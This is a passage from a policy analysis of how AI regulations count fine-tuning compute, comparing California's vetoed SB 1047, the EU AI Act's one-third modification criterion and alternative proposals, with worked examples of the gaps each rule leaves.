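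Reinforcement learning may not give models new abilities, however. In the same experiments, it steadily raised the models' chance of solving a problem at the first attempt, but the larger models' chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts stayed almost flat and sometimes fell. One interpretation is that the training made models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach. If so, pre-training compute would remain the better guide to what a model can do at all, although reliability also matters to anyone trying to misuse the model.

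*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), which uses a simplified mathematical model, also gives pre-training the largest share of an optimal budget. In that model, the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget at first and then falls. Neither paper provides much evidence about commercial models thousands of times larger.

A further difficulty with regulating by new compute is that the total is probably a worse guide to capability when most of it went on reinforcement learning than when most of it went on pre-training. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides reinforcement learning compute into generating attempts, updating the model and scoring the attempts. Developers can split the same total among these in very different ways, and Wilhelm recommends that researchers always report the split alongside the total.

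### How SB 1047 would have counted

California came close to enacting a version of incremental counting. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed both houses in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists it as failed. The bill regulated "covered models", and until 2027, when a state agency could have changed the compute figures, a model could become one in two ways:

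- A developer trained it using more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million.
- A developer created it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

Fine-tuning below the second threshold would have produced a "covered model derivative", a category that also included copies combined with other software. The developer would have calculated the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training.

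The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, explains that responsibility for the model "switches over" to the fine-tuner at 3 × 10^25 operations. The bill therefore used the base model's compute to determine whether a derivative was covered and the new compute to determine who was responsible for it.

Under a still earlier draft, the California Legislature's version of 5 June 2024, a model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 per cent of the original compute. For a base model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, this relative threshold equals the fixed one, 3 × 10^25 FLOP. For a base model trained with 10^27 FLOP, it would have allowed 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP of fine-tuning, more than eight times the fixed threshold.

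The table applies the final bill to three cases, with costs at Heim and Koessler's prices.

| Case | Base model | New compute | Result under SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital adapts a covered model to clinical notes | 2 × 10^26 ($140 million) | 10^21 ($700) | No new covered model; the base model's developer stays responsible |
| A company trains the same model much further | 2 × 10^26 ($140 million) | 4 × 10^25 ($28 million) | New covered model; the company is responsible |
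| A company trains a smaller model much further | 9 × 10^25 ($63 million) | 6 × 10^25 ($42 million) | Probably not covered; nobody is responsible |

The hospital's model was meant to be a covered model derivative, but the definition includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes almost all fine-tuning. The draft that the Assembly committee analysed had no cost condition on fine-tuning. Legislators probably added one to the definition of a covered model, to protect small fine-tuners, and then copied it into the definition of a derivative, where it excludes the small fine-tunes that definition was meant to include. The hospital would have had no developer duties either way. The error mattered more for the base model's developer, whose duties toward derivatives, read literally, would not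 have covered the cheapest and most common kind.

The company in the second case would have become a developer, although it used only a fifth as much compute as the base model. It would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and hire an independent auditor every year. Before release, it would also have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. A plain incremental rule with a single threshold of 10^26 would not have covered this company. The bill's lower threshold for fine-tuning partly accounts for the fact that a fine-tuner starts from a strong model.

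That allowance would have weakened as chips got cheaper. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations costs about $21 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. They report that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, so the cost would fall below $10 million in a little over two years. The fine-tuner would then no longer meet the cost condition.

The third case is the gap that Pistillo and Villalobos found. The company adds twice the compute that the fine-tuning clause requires, but the clause applies only to fine-tuning a covered model, and this base model is not covered. A single company that did all the training would have used 1.5 × 10^26 operations, spent $105 million and produced a covered model.

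Pistillo and Villalobos say only that fine-tuning "appears" not to count in such a case, and the bill's structure supports their reading. If "trained using" included compute that another company had used, every derivative of a covered model would have been a covered model under the first clause, and the fine-tuning clause would have had no purpose. A court might still have assessed further training of a smaller model under the first clause as ordinary training, because the bill defined fine-tuning as further training of a covered model or its derivative. But a developer also had to train the model "using a sufficient quantity of computing power and cost", and the second company's own 6 × 10^25 would not have been sufficient.

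Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* reads the $100 million test as including a developer's own fine-tuning costs. If that is right, a company could not have stayed under the threshold by splitting its training into two runs, and the gap would have existed only where two companies divided the work. Pistillo and Villalobos would close the gap by counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute.

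### Whether the base model is already regulated

When critics object that incremental counting leaves inherited capabilities unregulated, its supporters usually reply that the base-model provider is already regulated. One careful assessment by the company that trained the model can replace thousands of near-identical ones by people less able to do them.

This works only if the provider's assessment anticipates what other people will do with the weights. SB 1047 required developers to address derivatives and later modifications in their testing procedures, and it barred them from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause a critical harm. Developers of open-weight models disputed whether they could meet these requirements.

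The Assembly committee's analysis also raises doubts, citing OpenAI's claim that its models start to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee puts at roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many. Yet the bill would have held the original developer responsible for a model until someone else had added compute equal to nearly a third of the original amount.

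Heim and Koessler's advice that evaluators should fine-tune the model themselves partly answers this concern. A provider can afford to imitate many kinds of $700 modification before release, but it can't realistically test every way another company might spend $20 million. Even small modifications can change risk in ways the provider fails to anticipate. Still, the advice answers the concern better for light fine-tuning than for heavy training, provided that someone has assessed the base model.

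If the base model is below the threshold, nobody has to. Under a plain incremental rule, how far the total can then rise above T, with neither B nor N exceeding it, depends on the ratio N/B, here called r:

- If r is 1 or less, B reaches T first, and the total can be at most (1 + r) × T.
- If r is more than 1, N reaches T first, and the total can be at most (1 + 1/r) × T.

If fine-tuning uses 1 per cent of the base model's compute, the derivative's total can exceed the threshold by only 1 per cent before the base model is regulated. Composer 2's fine-tuning used 3 times its base model's compute, and at that ratio the limit is 33 per cent. At Composer 2.5's ratio of 5.7 it is about 18 per cent, because the new compute alone almost reaches the threshold. The excess is largest when the second company uses as much compute as the first, which allows a total of up to 2T. A base model just under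 the threshold is therefore a minor problem for a single round of typical fine-tuning, but a serious one when companies of similar size build on each other's work.

The reply also fails if the base model is older than the law. SB 1047 placed its main duties on developers before they began training and before they released a model, so a provider that had already published its weights would have done neither set of checks. Annual reviews and audits might still have applied, but by then anyone could have downloaded the model. This problem affects far more models at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP than at the Californian threshold of 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above the Californian threshold at the end of 2024 but counted around 20 above the European one. The problem should shrink as old models fall behind, unless someone trains them heavily enough to catch up.

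A base-model provider in another country may have duties that no regulator can enforce in practice. A fine-tuner may also not disclose its base model, as when Cursor released Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5. The Decoder reports that the connection came out after Kimi employees examined Composer 2, and that Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". A regulator that doesn't know which base model a product uses can't check whether anyone assessed that model, and incremental counting gives the fine-tuner no reason to disclose it.

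Cursor might still be covered, because it did so much of the training. At Composer 2.5's ratio of new compute to base-model compute, the new compute alone would exceed 10^25 FLOP for any base model above about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that only lightly fine-tuned the same base model would have no duties.

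## The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act has wording that supports both cumulative and incremental counting. Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk when the "cumulative" computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, one of the explanatory statements that precede the Act's articles and guide their interpretation, counts pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning toward that total and doesn't limit the count to one company's work. But Recital 109 states that when someone modifies or fine-tunes a model, a provider's obligations "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning".

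The Act does not specify when a fine-tuner becomes a provider. Recital 97 states that people may modify or fine-tune models "into new models", but not how much modification that takes. The European Commission had to supply an answer, and it published two quite different ones within three months.

### The April 2025 draft

The first was a working document from the Commission's AI Office, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, open for comment from 22 April to 22 May 2025. It borrowed a principle from the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls". By analogy, only a substantial modification would make a fine-tuner a provider. With B for the base model's compute and N for the new compute, as before, the draft presumed that a modifier became:

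- an ordinary provider, with the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, if N exceeded a third of 10^22 FLOP (about 3 × 10^21);
- a systemic-risk provider, if the base model already posed systemic risk and N exceeded a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3 × 10^24);
- a systemic-risk provider, if the base model did not pose systemic risk but B + N exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and the modifier knew B or could reasonably be expected to know it.

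The draft proposed 10^22 FLOP as the threshold for a general-purpose model, which the Commission later raised to 10^23. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a third of 10^22 FLOP costs about $2,300 in chip time, and a third of 10^25 costs about $2.3 million.

The AI Office included the cumulative test because, without it, nobody would have had to assess a derivative that crossed the threshold when its base model was below it. The draft did not apply the test to base models already above the threshold, so it avoided the usual complaint that cumulative counting covers a $170 fine-tune of Llama 3.1 405B.

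However, the combination produced an odd jump in how much compute a modifier could add. Someone who started from a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would have become a systemic-risk provider after adding 10^23 FLOP, or about $70,000 of training. Someone who started from a model trained with slightly more compute, 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, could have added 33 times as much without becoming one.

The draft also used the two fixed amounts to decide when a provider's own further training produced a distinct model, so Meta and an outside company would have faced similar tests. The final version applies such a test only to outsiders.

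### The July 2025 guidelines

Under the European Commission's final guidelines, published on 18 July 2025, a modifier takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes how general or capable the model is, or how much systemic risk it poses. The "indicative criterion" for such a change, given in paragraph 60, is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used for the original model (B/3). The draft guidelines had set the trigger at a third of a legal threshold (T/3).

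For any base model above the relevant threshold, B/3 is larger than T/3, so the final trigger is more lenient than the draft's. For Llama 3.1 405B it is about 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the draft's figure. Orrick's comparison of the two texts describes the threshold as unchanged, but the final text applies the same fraction to a different quantity.

The Commission gives a separate reason for each group of duties that a modifier takes on. A change of this size may matter to regulators and to companies that build on the model, which justifies documentation. It probably involved a lot of data, which justifies a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. If the base model poses systemic risk, the modified model probably poses significantly different risk, and the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the difference.

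These reasons support having a trigger somewhere, but neither text explains why it should be a third rather than a tenth or a half, or cites an experiment on this. The foreseeability argument is also harder to make for a relative trigger. In April the AI Office thought a provider could not be expected to have accounted for a modification of more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. By July, the implied limit for the provider of Llama 3.1 405B was about 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP, and for a base model of 10^26 FLOP it would be 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Perhaps a change is easier to foresee when it is small relative to the original training, but the guidelines don't argue this.

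The Commission explains that the trigger is relative because a share of B treats models equally whatever their number of parameters. It does not treat models equally if they were trained on different amounts of data, as two examples in the guidelines' annex show. One model has 2.5 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens, and the other has 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens. For full fine-tuning, a third of B corresponds to 4 trillion new tokens for the first model and 12 trillion for the second. A company that trained each model on another 6 trillion tokens would become a provider only of the first, although the new data could be identical. This weakens the reason for the copyright duties, since 6 trillion tokens is a significant amount of data however much was used to train the original model.

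### Fixed triggers when the base model's compute is unknown

Paragraph 61 sets a fixed threshold for modifiers who cannot be expected to know the base model's training compute and cannot estimate it. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the base model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The draft's main rule thus became the fallback, with the lower figure adjusted to match the new threshold for a general-purpose model.

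Some summaries, such as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, list the two fixed amounts beneath the one-third criterion as if they were its ordinary values. A company that relied on this overview and planned to add 4 × 10^24 FLOP to Llama 3.1 405B would wrongly conclude that it was about to become a provider.

Not knowing B lowers the trigger because base models are normally above the threshold for their tier. The trigger falls by a factor of 3.8 for Llama 3.1 405B and 6.3 for a base model of 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The reduction is largest for base models just below the systemic-risk threshold. A modifier of a 9 × 10^24 FLOP base model may add up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP if they know B, but only about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 90 times less, if they don't.

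A modifier therefore has good reason to estimate B, and usually can if the provider has published the number of parameters and training tokens. But a modifier who cannot estimate B may also be unable to tell whether the base model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and so which of the two fixed amounts applies. The two amounts differ by a factor of 100.

### Four modifications under both texts

The table applies the draft and the final guidelines to four cases. The base model is Llama 3.1 405B in the second and third cases, and could be a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens in the fourth. The last column assumes that the modifier knows the base model's tier but cannot estimate B.

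| Base model (B) | New compute (N) | N / B | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines | July 2025 guidelines, B unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 22% | Systemic-risk provider | Not a provider | Provider, tier uncertain |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 11% | Systemic-risk provider | Not a provider | Systemic-risk provider |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 32% | Systemic-risk provider | Not a provider | Systemic-risk provider |
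| 6.3 × 10^23 | 10^22 | 1.6% | Ordinary provider | Not a provider | Not a provider |

All four modifiers would have been providers under the draft, but none is a provider under the compute criterion in the final guidelines if they know B. The change most clearly helps the last modifier, who spent about $7,000 and would have had to document their work and summarise their data for the AI Office's purposes.

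In the first case, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold, so the draft's cumulative test would have covered the model. The final guidelines no longer use that test to decide whether a modifier becomes a provider, and they give no reason for the change. Neither the base model's provider nor the modifier has to assess systemic risk.

In the third case, the new compute alone exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so a company that used the same amount to train a model from scratch would be presumed to have a systemic-risk model. Here the company gets a much stronger model by modifying an existing one, for the same money (about $8.4 million in chip time), and has no provider obligations. This can happen with any base model above 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the amount of exempt training grows with the base model's compute. At B = 10^26, a modifier can add more than three times the systemic-risk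 threshold and remain exempt.

The law already treats Llama 3.1 405B as posing systemic risk, so Meta must assess it. That is one defence of this outcome, but the assessment protects the public only as far as Meta can predict what someone else will do with nearly 5 trillion tokens of further training.

The result in the third case also depends on a fairly precise value for B. If Llama 3.1 405B had taken 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, only 8 per cent less than the usual estimate, a third of B would be 1.17 × 10^25 and the company would be a systemic-risk provider. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, whereas the draft presumed an approximation valid if it changed the result by less than 5 per cent.

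### When a modifier must add the base model's compute

The one-third criterion compares N with B instead of adding them, but the annex to the guidelines shows that the Commission kept some cumulative counting for modifiers.

Paragraph 115 gives "training compute" the two meanings from the first section, a narrower one and a cumulative one. The cumulative meaning applies to models with systemic risk and "for the purpose of assessing whether" a model has it. Under paragraph 118, the provider of a model built from existing weights must include the compute used to train those weights. This covers models that use them for "weight initialisation", which means starting training from existing weights instead of random ones. A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so the base model's compute counts.

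The full test for a modifier therefore works as follows:

1. If N is no more than a third of B, the compute criterion indicates that the modifier is not a provider, and they have no reason to calculate a total.
2. If N is more than a third of B and the base model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too.
3. If N is more than a third of B and the base model does not pose systemic risk, the modifier adds B and N. If the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the modified model poses systemic risk.

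The cumulative reading is clearly the better one. Although the guidelines' section on modifiers who become systemic-risk providers discusses only base models that already pose systemic risk, the definition in paragraph 115 has no exception for modifiers. A footnote on notifications also lists the general 10^25 threshold alongside the special rule for modified systemic-risk models. Recital 109 might suggest that modifiers should answer only for their own compute, but it limits what a provider must do, not how to classify the model.

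The company that trained the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section on 10 trillion extra tokens becomes a provider, because the new compute is two thirds of B. It also becomes a systemic-risk provider, because the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, although neither the base model nor the new training exceeded 10^25 alone.

The Commission counts cumulatively once a modifier is a provider. This closes the gap below the threshold for base models up to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, because a modifier must add more than a third of the base model's compute to take such a model past 10^25. The gap remains for base models between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. A single modifier can use it to reach a total of at most 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP, a third over the threshold, compared with double the threshold under incremental counting.

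The two meanings of "training compute" also affect the one-third comparison. For a base model without systemic risk, the narrower meaning seems to apply, which excludes compute that did not directly contribute to parameter updates. This could matter a great deal for reinforcement learning, where generating attempts can take much of the compute. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning on a base model trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, with 60 per cent used for attempts and 40 per cent for updates. The new compute is half of the base model's compute if the attempts count and a fifth if they don't.

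The guidelines do not explicitly address the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. They require providers to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data only in the cumulative figure, which suggests leaving attempts out of the narrower one. A regulator could argue that attempts contribute directly to training because each update is calculated from them. For companies like Cursor, which do a lot of reinforcement learning on other companies' models, this may be the most important question the Commission has left open.

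### Successive modifiers

The one-third criterion applies to each modifier separately. If several companies each add slightly less than a third, none becomes a provider under the criterion, however large the total. In the table, the base model starts at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and each company adds 30 per cent of the compute behind the model it downloaded.

| Developer | New compute | Total |
|---|---|---|
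| Base-model provider | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Company A | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.17 × 10^25 |
| Company B | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.52 × 10^25 |
| Company C | 4.6 × 10^24 | 1.98 × 10^25 |

Each step multiplies the total compute by 1.3, so three companies multiply it by 1.3^3, or about 2.2. The last model has nearly twice the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and no company in the chain has had to assess it. The draft would have covered company A immediately, because its total is above 10^25.

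The arithmetic depends on what the Commission means by the "original model". The natural meaning is the model that the modifier started from. But because A never became a provider, one could argue that the first developer is still the "original provider" and that B and C should compare their compute with 9 × 10^24. On that reading, B's share is 39 per cent and C's is 51 per cent, so both become providers. They could avoid this by adding only 2.7 × 10^24 each, but the total would still pass double the original 9 × 10^24 once a fourth company did the same.

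Successive modifiers could also accumulate compute under the draft's fixed amounts, but more slowly than under the final rule. Once a base model was above the systemic-risk threshold, each modifier could add up to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP without becoming a systemic-risk provider, although the ordinary duties began at about 3 × 10^21. Doubling the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B would have taken 12 such modifiers, compared with three adding 30 per cent each under the final rule.

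One company could also divide its own training into several rounds. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not specify whether a modifier's changes over time add up toward the third. The firm advises companies to keep a running total, because both the Act and the guidelines emphasise a model's whole life cycle. This advice is sensible because, if each round counted separately, a company could avoid the rule by saving its model and resuming training the next day. The Commission's reasons for the trigger also apply equally to one long run and several short ones. The guidelines provide no similar basis for adding up the work of unrelated companies.

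Merging creates a related gap. Developers sometimes merge two models by averaging their weights. Suppose two companies each add 2 × 10^24 FLOP to the same base model, which was trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and someone else averages the results. Paragraph 118 requires a provider to count the compute behind all the merged weights, which comes to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP if the shared base counts once. But the one-third criterion makes none of the three a provider, because each company added 29 per cent of the base model's compute and the person who merged the models added almost none.

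### Other ways to become a provider

The legal test in the guidelines is whether a modification significantly changes the model. The threshold of a third of B is only an indication of such a change, though the draft had used the stronger word "presumed". In principle, a much smaller modification could qualify if it significantly changed the model's systemic risk, for example by removing its safeguards, and a larger one might not if it changed very little.

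In its FAQ, the European Commission tells developers that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute. The Stack, a technology news site, reported the rule similarly. After saying this, the Commission would probably find it awkward to fine someone whose modification used far less than a third of that compute, even if the wording of the guidelines would allow it.

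Orrick raises the possibility, based on its reading of the Blue Guide, that a company is responsible for a modified model it markets under its own name or trademark, even below the one-third trigger. The Act's definition of a provider does refer to marketing under one's own name, but under the guidelines a modifier becomes a provider "only if" there is a significant change. If rebranding were enough, most companies that publish a fine-tuned model would be providers, and the one-third criterion would rarely make a difference.

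The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court might conclude that Article 51(2) does not exempt the modifier in the first row of the worked table, whose model has a cumulative total above 10^25. The practical risk is small for now, because only the Commission enforces these obligations and it has committed to basing enforcement on the guidelines.

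When developers can fine-tune a model only through the original provider's interface, it is also unclear who modified it. The Commission would decide this case by case and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it on their own chips clearly has that control.

### Duties in each tier

An ordinary provider's duties come from Articles 53 and 54. A modifier must document the modification for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy that covers the new data, and publish a summary of that data. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The guidelines closely follow recital 109 here and do not require a modifier to reconstruct the original provider's documentation. A modifier who releases the result under a qualifying open licence needs only the copyright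 policy and the data summary.

The provider of a systemic-risk model has these duties without the open-licence exemptions, as well as the upper-tier duties in Articles 52 and 55 described in the first section. Its notification to the Commission must state the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. A modifier who knows B only to within 30 per cent will often be unable to give a meaningful second figure.

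Whether recital 109 also limits the upper-tier duties is less clear. The draft guidelines stated that it did not, and that a modifier would have to assess systemic risk "anew for the modified model", using whatever information was available about the original. The final guidelines omit that sentence and require the modifier to comply with the obligations of a systemic-risk provider, limiting only the Article 53 duties to the modification. The Commission's FAQ describes the limit more generally, as a duty to document the changes and the new data rather than the entire model.

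The draft's position still makes more sense for risk assessment. A company can document its own data separately from Meta's, but it cannot test its fine-tuning separately from the weights it changed. If the modified model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, that ability may depend on both the original and the new training. The modifier can reasonably reuse the original provider's findings, but only after checking that they still hold.

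A modifier in the upper tier can also use its notification to contest the presumption. The burden of proof is on the modifier, its duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments, and safety measures are not grounds for exemption. But the guidelines define high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models at the time, so the standard is not fixed. A company that modifies a model from 2024 could therefore use benchmark results to argue that the modified model is now well behind the frontier. This is probably the best way to get an exemption for a company that does heavy but specialised training on an old base model.

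The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* confirms that providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that a third party who significantly changes one of these models does not get the extension and must comply from 2 August 2025. If that is right, a company could have to assess a modified model up to two years before the original provider has to finish assessing the original, and with less information to start from.

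### Enforcement since August 2026

In late August 2026, a few weeks after the Commission gained the power to fine providers, the Swedish version of the European Commission's page still offered the July 2025 guidelines for download. In them, the Commission wrote that few modifications may currently meet the one-third criterion, that more may do so as modifiers use more compute, and that its approach may change with the technology and the market.

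The AI Office seems to prefer discussion to fines. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, which summarises another FAQ from the office, reports that officials have relied mainly on technical discussions with companies about compliance. They expected these to intensify after August 2026 and would use formal powers when they proved insufficient. According to CADE, the same FAQ links a modifier's obligations to its operational control over the resulting system and to the extent of the modification. It is unclear whether the AI Office has applied the one-third criterion to a particular company.

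## Other rules between the two

The European Commission's one-third rule is a compromise because it compares new compute with old to decide who becomes a provider, but adds the two to decide the model's tier. Other proposed compromises use a lower fraction, count cumulatively but exempt certain kinds of company, or are based less on compute and more on how the modification changed the model.

### A 15 per cent trigger

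Pistillo and Villalobos wanted a rule for the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP that would separate ordinary fine-tuning from "disguised model retraining". They would ignore the new compute (N) unless it exceeds 15 per cent of the base model's compute (B), in which case they would test whether B + N exceeds the threshold.

Unlike the Commission's third, their fraction comes with a derivation. They looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model, using the scaling law from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper:

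1. In that paper's data, the standard deviation of the loss is about 1 per cent.
2. To be 95 per cent sure that an improvement is real, they require the loss to fall by about two standard deviations, or 2 per cent.
3. They take loss to be proportional to C^(-0.15), where C is training compute.
4. The ratio of new to old compute must therefore satisfy ratio^(-0.15) = 0.98, which gives 0.98^(-1/0.15) = 1.144.

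The answer is 14.4 per cent more compute, which they round up to 15 per cent to avoid false positives.

This method is appealing because its trigger follows from a stated purpose. If fine-tuning rarely gives a model new general abilities, a regulator can ignore it until there is enough fine-tuning to add them, and a scaling law is a reasonable way to estimate that point.

The third step, however, omits the Chinchilla law's floor, a level of loss that no amount of training can get below. The exponent of about 0.15 applies only to the loss above that floor. If the floor made up half of a model's loss, a 2 per cent fall in the total would be a 4 per cent fall in the part above the floor, and would take 0.96^(-1/0.15), or 1.31, times the compute. If the floor made up four fifths, the same fall would take twice the compute. In the published fit, the floor accounts for most of a large model's loss,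 so including it would support a trigger well above 15 per cent, and probably above a third.

The result also depends on how precisely researchers can measure loss. If the standard deviation were half as large, the smallest detectable fall would be 1 per cent and the trigger would drop to 7 per cent, even though the models and their risks would be the same.

A further assumption is that fine-tuning compute has the same effect as pre-training compute. The exponent describes how loss falls when developers increase a model's size and its data together, using broad text. A fine-tuner usually keeps the base model's size and often trains on narrow data, so the general loss may fall by less than the law predicts, or rise.

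A 15 per cent cut-off can also miss fine-tuning that substantially improves a model. Pistillo and Villalobos quote researchers who say that one method, UL2R, can drastically improve performance on practical tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pre-training compute. They also plot test scores for three families of models whose fine-tuning took less than 10 per cent of the training compute, and conclude that fine-tuning can have a significant effect, particularly on narrow tasks. Fifteen per cent may be a workable cut-off, but the evidence doesn't show that new capabilities first appear at that level.

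One of their figures is wrong and makes the rule look broader than it is. They write that, with a 15 per cent trigger, models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall within the 10^26 threshold. Adding 15 per cent to such a model brings the total to only 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. For a 15 per cent addition to reach the threshold, the base model must have taken at least 10^26 / 1.15, or about 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A fine-tuner starting from 1.5 × 10^25 would have to add 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 5.7 times the original compute. That is possible, since Cursor reports about that ratio for Composer 2.5, but it is far more than 15 per cent. The mistake may have arisen because 1.5 × 10^25 is 15 per cent of the threshold itself.

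The correction strengthens their claim that the rule would spare small organisations. Anyone who starts from a base model below 10^26 FLOP would be covered only if they added at least 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $9 million in chip time at Heim and Koessler's prices. At the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the minimum cost would be about $900,000.

A lower fraction also narrows the gap just below the threshold. A single fine-tuner could exceed the threshold by at most 15 per cent without taking on any duties, compared with a third under the Commission's rule. Pistillo and Villalobos would add up training done in instalments, so one company could not avoid the rule by stopping and restarting. They don't specify whether instalments by different companies count together. If those are counted separately, six companies that each add 14 per cent could more than double a model's compute.

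The proposal needs another provision for base models that are already over the threshold. Read literally, it only settles whether to count N, and B alone puts any derivative of such a model over the threshold. That can't be the intention, because the proposal is meant to avoid burdening individuals and small organisations. A legislator would have to specify that a fine-tuner has no duties until N exceeds 15 per cent of B. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would allow 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP of further training, or about 2.3 trillion tokens, costing about $4 million.

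In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Williams, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI suggest two different 10 per cent thresholds. In one example, the base-model provider must prevent fine-tuning that uses more than 10 per cent of the original compute, or carry out extra checks before allowing it. A provider that publishes its weights can't enforce such a limit. Elsewhere, the researchers suggest that using 10 per cent of the legal compute threshold could be one sign that a modification is risky. Under the European threshold, that is 10^24 FLOP, which they consider a very high starting point. For Llama 3.1 405B, the Commission's rule allows nearly 13 times that amount.

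### Cumulative counting with a filter on the developer

Curl proposes counting compute cumulatively but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. The rule would apply to Google and Microsoft but not to Airbnb.

Such a filter keeps the main benefit of cumulative counting for the companies most likely to train a model past the threshold, since they would have to count all the compute that went into it. An exempt company that fine-tunes Qwen, for example, would not need to know how much compute Alibaba used, whereas any rule based on a fraction of B requires that figure.

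The filter's reach depends on the definition of "AI development". To meet Curl's own concerns, it has to include companies like Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI. Cursor clearly qualifies now that it trains Composer. But a definition that required heavy spending on training could exclude a company that mostly builds products around other people's models and fine-tunes them lightly. One that only required selling AI products could cover almost any software company with a chatbot. Curl accepts that his approach has ambiguities and doesn't propose a definition.

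Even with a clear definition, coverage would depend on the company rather than the model. If a pharmaceutical company with no AI products trained a frontier-scale open-weight model on its own biological data, the company would be exempt, even though the resulting model could significantly affect biological risk. Microsoft would be covered if it lightly fine-tuned the same base model for a call centre, but Airbnb would be exempt if it did the same work.

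A revenue floor is easier to apply. Williams and colleagues say a good criterion should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and avoid covering too many people. They assess several criteria, including a developer's size, measured by revenue, market value or number of employees. They consider size fairly easy to measure and likely to select the developers with the most resources, but "not a good proxy for risk".

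A revenue floor misses start-ups that may have hundreds of millions of dollars from investors but almost no sales. It also misses non-profit laboratories that may have little revenue, and individuals, who can remove a model's safeguards for very little money. The floor also partly reopens the gap that cumulative counting closes. In the earlier example, about $17 million of chip time took a model past the Californian threshold. A start-up without revenue could afford that, and nobody would then have to assess the finished model.

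Revenue also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. A start-up could publish a model's weights while the company is exempt and pass the revenue floor a year later, when it is too late to assess the model before release. These problems are less serious if passing the floor only adds duties, as in SB 53, than if a developer has no duties below it.

Control over the weights is another possible filter. According to Williams and colleagues, it would select developers who may be better able to reduce risks, though some could see it as unfair to open models. It would not distinguish large fine-tuners of open-weight models from small ones, because all of them have the weights.

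### Adding a risk check to the compute trigger

A fraction and a filter share a weakness: neither depends on what the fine-tuning did. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would keep the Commission's compute trigger and add a second way to become a provider. Under their "compute and consequence scanning" test, a fine-tuner becomes a provider if either of these is true:

- the new compute exceeds a third of the original compute;
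- a consequence scan indicates that the modification creates major risks.

A consequence scan is a structured review of who could be affected by a change and how. It draws on failure mode and effects analysis, a method for listing the ways a product or process could fail and ranking them by severity, likelihood and how easily someone would notice.

Under this test, training a model on well-curated industrial data would usually not make a company a provider. Training it on hate speech would, even with very little compute, and so would training it on news reports that contain personal data, because the model might falsely accuse someone of a crime. A company that caused a major change in any risk relevant to the AI Act would take on the ordinary provider's duties, but it would take on the upper-tier duties only if the change affected systemic risk.

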